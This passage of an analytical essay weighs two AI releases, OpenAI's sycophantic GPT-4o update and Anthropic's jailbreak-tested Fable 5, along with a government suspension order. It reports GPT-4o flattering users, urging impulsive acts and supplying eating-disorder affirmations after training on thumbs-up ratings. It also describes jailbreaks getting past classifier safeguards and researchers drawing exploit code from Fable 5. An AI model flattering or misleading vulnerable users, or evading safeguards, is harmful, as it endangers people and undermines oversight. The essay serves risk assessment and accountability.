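| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Yes | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release of an advanced model | Yes | Proposed |
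| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would require a firm to get permission before releasing an advanced model, so delay would be the default whenever the evidence was unclear. That suits a precautionary standard, but a slow regulator could hold back useful products without facing a lawsuit from the people who would have benefited. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a model but give it no binding safety standards to apply.

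The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three that would directly address the pace of development as well as individual models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

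## Two releases judged step by step

Readers who want a verdict today have to judge for themselves, without a court or regulator, and two releases have left enough evidence to attempt it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and the chatbot began to flatter people and agree with them. In June 2026 Anthropic released to the public a safeguarded version of a model whose skill at finding software flaws it considered dangerous. Three days later, the US government forced the company to switch it off.

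The standard here is each release's expected net benefit, compared with the best option the firm had at the time. For both firms, that option was probably a short delay for more testing.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term sycophancy for a model's pursuit of human approval at the expense of better answers. It can be dangerous as well as irritating. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg.

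The fault came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In post-training, a set of reward signals scores the model's responses. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off and others worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly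 flagged sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on the standard tests of behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. OpenAI decided to launch it because the users who tried it liked it.

The A/B test was poor evidence about this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-ups. People often enjoy flattery, so flattery can help a model pass such a test. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same result.

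The testers' warning was too vague to prove that OpenAI recognised the danger, and no firm could cancel a launch every time somebody thought a model felt odd. Two other criticisms are fairer, and would apply even if the launch had gone well. OpenAI launched without a test for a failure its staff had already discussed, and it relied on a measure on which that failure could raise the model's score.

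Outsiders can estimate how many vulnerable people were exposed to the update, but not how much harm it did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the percentages that OpenAI published in October 2025 already applied in April, about 750,000 users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and about 350,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither post-mortem gives the rate at which the update responded badly to these people, or compares it with the previous version's rate, so outsiders can't complete the harm formula.

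OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days, and OpenAI took most of that time to discover the problem. Restoring the old version couldn't undo any decisions that people had already made on ChatGPT's advice.

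Users would have lost little if OpenAI had waited, because they already had the previous version and the company expected only "a fairly subtle update". The release was therefore too risky compared with a short delay. OpenAI also described the launch as "the wrong call", though it wrote that after seeing the result.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, hallucination and a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update, so people who confided in ChatGPT that weekend had no warning that its behavior had changed.

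### Claude Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic had a much clearer idea of what could go wrong with its model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

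Anthropic limited the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that defenders could find and repair such flaws first. It said a wider release of such models would require progress on safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, but didn't say how much progress.

Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners and Fable 5 to everyone. They were the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers checked for dangerous requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, and for the time being it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model.

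The known failure was jailbreaking, which means getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one forbidden behavior, while a universal one unlocks a wide range. Participants in a public bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this and wrote that probably nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect an attack before it spread, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

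A thousand hours without success doesn't rule out much. If each hour has the same independent chance of success, then by the rule of three, the result is consistent with a rate as high as about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours. Ten equally skilled attackers working full time would spend 400 hours on the problem in a week. The institute's progress was also a more specific warning than anything OpenAI's testers reported in 2025. In Anthropic's favour, it had looked for the failure, told the public what testers found, and added further defences in case the classifiers failed.

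A serious jailbreak could be expensive. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it admitted the figure is hard to estimate. If attackers using Fable 5 raised that cost by 1% for a year, they would do $5 billion of damage. Anthropic could switch off the hosted model, but it couldn't take back an attack tool already made with it.

The benefits may also be large. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line program in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. But Anthropic chose that example, and customers would still have had Opus 4.8 while they waited, so releasing in June instead of July brought less benefit than the example suggests.

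On the public evidence, releasing Fable 5 was defensible. Anthropic had given defenders a two-month head start, restricted the most dangerous uses and kept the power to withdraw the model. But this verdict is less certain than the one on GPT-4o. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", and it launched the model when the UK institute had only begun its search. In addition, most of the evidence that the safeguards worked comes from Anthropic itself.

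### The order to suspend Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's article *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter didn't give specific details of the government's concern.

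The order came after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Willison (2026) quotes an expert who considered the behavior only ordinary defensive work, in which people find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

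The government gave a broader reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that the decision hadn't needed review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

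There is a reasonable case for acting first. Officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish, and Anthropic could restore a hosted model quickly, while nobody could undo a successful attack. This argument is strongest for the first day or two, when few people had checked Amazon's findings, and weakens once tests show that the technique adds nothing to what weaker models can do. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to repair software. Some of them got it back two weeks later, under a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

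The government's handling of the order is harder to defend. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but restricted access for foreign nationals of every country, and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's files. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If that is true, officials reversed their decision within days.

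Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department to disclose its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the department to lift the restrictions.

Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releases. Spencer Fane notes that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls but did not say what would lead it to.

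Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considers the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't easily check this, because officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*).

Neither the order nor its withdrawal settles whether Anthropic took too much risk. Officials may have misread the Amazon report, or they may have known something Anthropic didn't. They may have lifted the order because of the new classifier or the promises, or because they wanted to end a political fight. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

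### The two releases side by side

In this table, certainty is high where a firm admitted something unflattering or outsiders could see the event for themselves.

| Step | GPT-4o update | Evidence and certainty | Fable 5 | Evidence and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Net benefit compared with a short delay | A choice of values, which evidence can't settle | Net benefit compared with another month of restricted access | A choice of values, which evidence can't settle |
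| Prior knowledge | Staff had discussed sycophancy but had no launch test for it | OpenAI's post-mortem; high | Anthropic knew the model's hacking ability and the UK institute's progress | Anthropic's launch post; high |
| Likely harm | Many small harms and perhaps some grave ones | No published failure rate; low | Small if the safeguards hold, possibly billions of dollars if they don't | Mostly the firm's own tests; low |
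| Reversibility | OpenAI restored the old model within about five days of starting the rollout | OpenAI's dates; high | Anthropic switched the model off on the day of the order | Public event; high |
| Oversight | OpenAI launched despite testers' vague doubts | OpenAI's post-mortem; medium, since it names no decision-maker | Outsiders tested the model, and the government could stop it but gave few reasons | Anthropic, Reuters and Harvard Law Review; medium |
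| Gains from not waiting | Slight | OpenAI's own expectation; medium | Useful to programmers, but they had Opus 4.8 | Examples chosen by the firm; low |
| Verdict | Too risky | Fairly sure | Defensible | Unsure |

### Which changes would reverse the verdicts

The entries for harm and gains are the least certain, so the calculations below show how wrong they would have to be to change the judgement. The figures are invented, except for ChatGPT's 500 million users and the $500 billion cost of cybercrime.

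Suppose two more weeks of testing GPT-4o would have cost each of its 500 million users 2 cents in lost benefits, or $10 million in total. Before the launch, staff should have seen a 10% chance of a serious personality fault that the tests would have caught. Such a fault would harm one user in 200, or 2.5 million people, before OpenAI could withdraw the update. The average harm, counting a few very grave cases, would be equivalent to losing $100. The expected harm is therefore 10% × 2.5 million × $100, or $25 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of waiting, so waiting is better.

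For Fable 5, suppose another month of restricted access would have cost users $50 million and cut the chance of a serious jailbreak from 10% to 5%. If a jailbreak raised the cost of cybercrime by 1% for a month, it would do about $417 million of damage. Waiting would then prevent about $21 million of expected harm, less than the $50 million it would cost users, so releasing would be better.

| Input | GPT-4o: waiting is better | Reverses if | Fable 5: releasing is better | Reverses if |
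|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Fault harms 1 user in 200 | Below 1 in 500 | Waiting cuts the chance of a jailbreak by 5 percentage points | Above 12 points |
| Severity | $100 for each person harmed | Below $40 | $417 million for each jailbreak | Above $1 billion |
| Cost of delay | $10 million | Above $25 million | $50 million | Below $21 million |

Each entry changes only one input, but smaller errors in several inputs can together change the conclusion. If waiting cut the chance of a jailbreak by 8 percentage points and a jailbreak did $700 million of damage, waiting would prevent $56 million of expected harm, and Anthropic should have waited.

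Either verdict would reverse if a single input were wrong by a factor of about two and a half. The verdict on GPT-4o is still the more reliable one, because OpenAI probably had a cheaper option. A two-day delay to follow up the testers' doubts would have cost about $1.4 million. If it had exposed the flattery, it would have been worthwhile even with a tenth of the assumed harm. Anthropic didn't have that option, because nobody could show in two days that Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak.

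The same figures can lead to a different verdict under a different standard. Waiting another month to release Fable 5 would have cost about 2.4 times the harm it prevented, so net benefit favours the release. But that ratio is well below the ceiling of ten times mentioned in HSE's old guidance, so under HSE's test Anthropic should have waited. OpenAI also fails HSE's test, by a wider margin.

A precautionary rule aimed at preventing catastrophe separates the two releases differently. It would allow the GPT-4o update, since a few days of flattery could not plausibly cause a global disaster. It might have delayed Fable 5 until the UK institute had finished, because the institute had found part of a specific route to serious misuse. Anthropic's own condition from April doesn't help decide this, because almost any improvement in the safeguards could count as "progress".

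### Good outcomes and total scores

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, it wrote that nobody had shown the company a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This was weak evidence of safety because the model had been public for only three days. Even a much longer period without such a report would prove less than it seems to.

Suppose a critic thinks a release is equally likely to carry a 1% risk of serious harm or a 20% risk. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that it was the riskier kind falls only from 50% to about 45%, because even a release with a 20% risk usually turns out well. If serious harm follows, the probability rises to 95%. Harm is therefore much stronger evidence of a large risk than a good outcome is of a small one. But harm wouldn't show that the firm could have known the risk was large. That depends on the evidence the firm had before release.

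The same caution applies to judging the Commerce Department's order. If nobody misused Fable 5 during the 18-day suspension, the order may have prevented an attack, or there may have been no attack to prevent.

Adding up scores can mislead in another way. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. It hasn't settled on a way to combine the ratings. Suppose each criterion gets 1 to 5 points and a security team adds them up:

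| Criterion | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | 1 | 5 |
| Number of tasks | 5 | 4 |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | 5 | 3 |
| Ease of finding it | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

Jailbreak A has the higher total, although it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. The team would therefore deal with it before Jailbreak B, which could help even an expert do serious damage. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them still ranks A slightly higher, at 125 to 120. If a jailbreak that adds nothing scored 0 for gain instead of 1, A's product would be 0 and B would come first.

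A total score for a whole release has the same weakness. Suppose reviewers had given the GPT-4o update 9 out of 10 each for defences against malicious users, popularity in trials, ease of withdrawal and the company's speed of response, but 1 for sycophancy testing. Its average would be 7.4, higher than that of an update with 7 in every area, and would hide the low score for sycophancy testing, the area where the update went wrong.

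Reviewers can avoid this by setting a minimum for each item as well as a total, but a minimum can also be too strict. Anthropic argues that disqualifying a model for a single narrow jailbreak would stop essentially all new releases by the leading developers. It makes more sense to disqualify a release for faults that no other strength can make up for, such as a plausible route to catastrophe in a model that the firm can't recall, or a grave danger to an identifiable group when the firm knows about the danger and has done nothing to reduce it.

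### From two releases to a firm or an industry

One release from each firm is not enough to show that Anthropic is careful and OpenAI careless. The releases were also 14 months apart and of very different kinds. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and this one attracted attention because it failed.

Suppose one firm takes too much risk in 5% of its releases and another in 20%. Random samples of 20 releases from each would contain, on average, one bad decision by the first firm and four by the second. But there is a 7% chance that the second firm's sample would contain no more than one. A critic would therefore need to judge dozens of releases in the same way.

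A firm's conduct also varies. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but in June 2026 its staff let a suspicious evaluation continue. In September, Anthropic followed Fable 5 with a general release of Fable 5.1, which had adjusted safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause doesn't prove that the June safeguards were too weak, since later models may need stronger ones.

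Findings about procedures apply to more cases than verdicts on individual launches do. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test in April 2025, so its earlier updates to GPT-4o probably weren't tested for sycophancy either, whether or not they caused trouble. The Commerce Department hasn't stated when it would block a model again, which leaves every American developer uncertain, not just Anthropic.

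Neither verdict settles whether the industry is moving too fast. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that existing models could do what Amazon's researchers had made it do. That is a fair answer to a complaint about one jailbreak, but judging the industry requires a baseline that doesn't rise with each new model.
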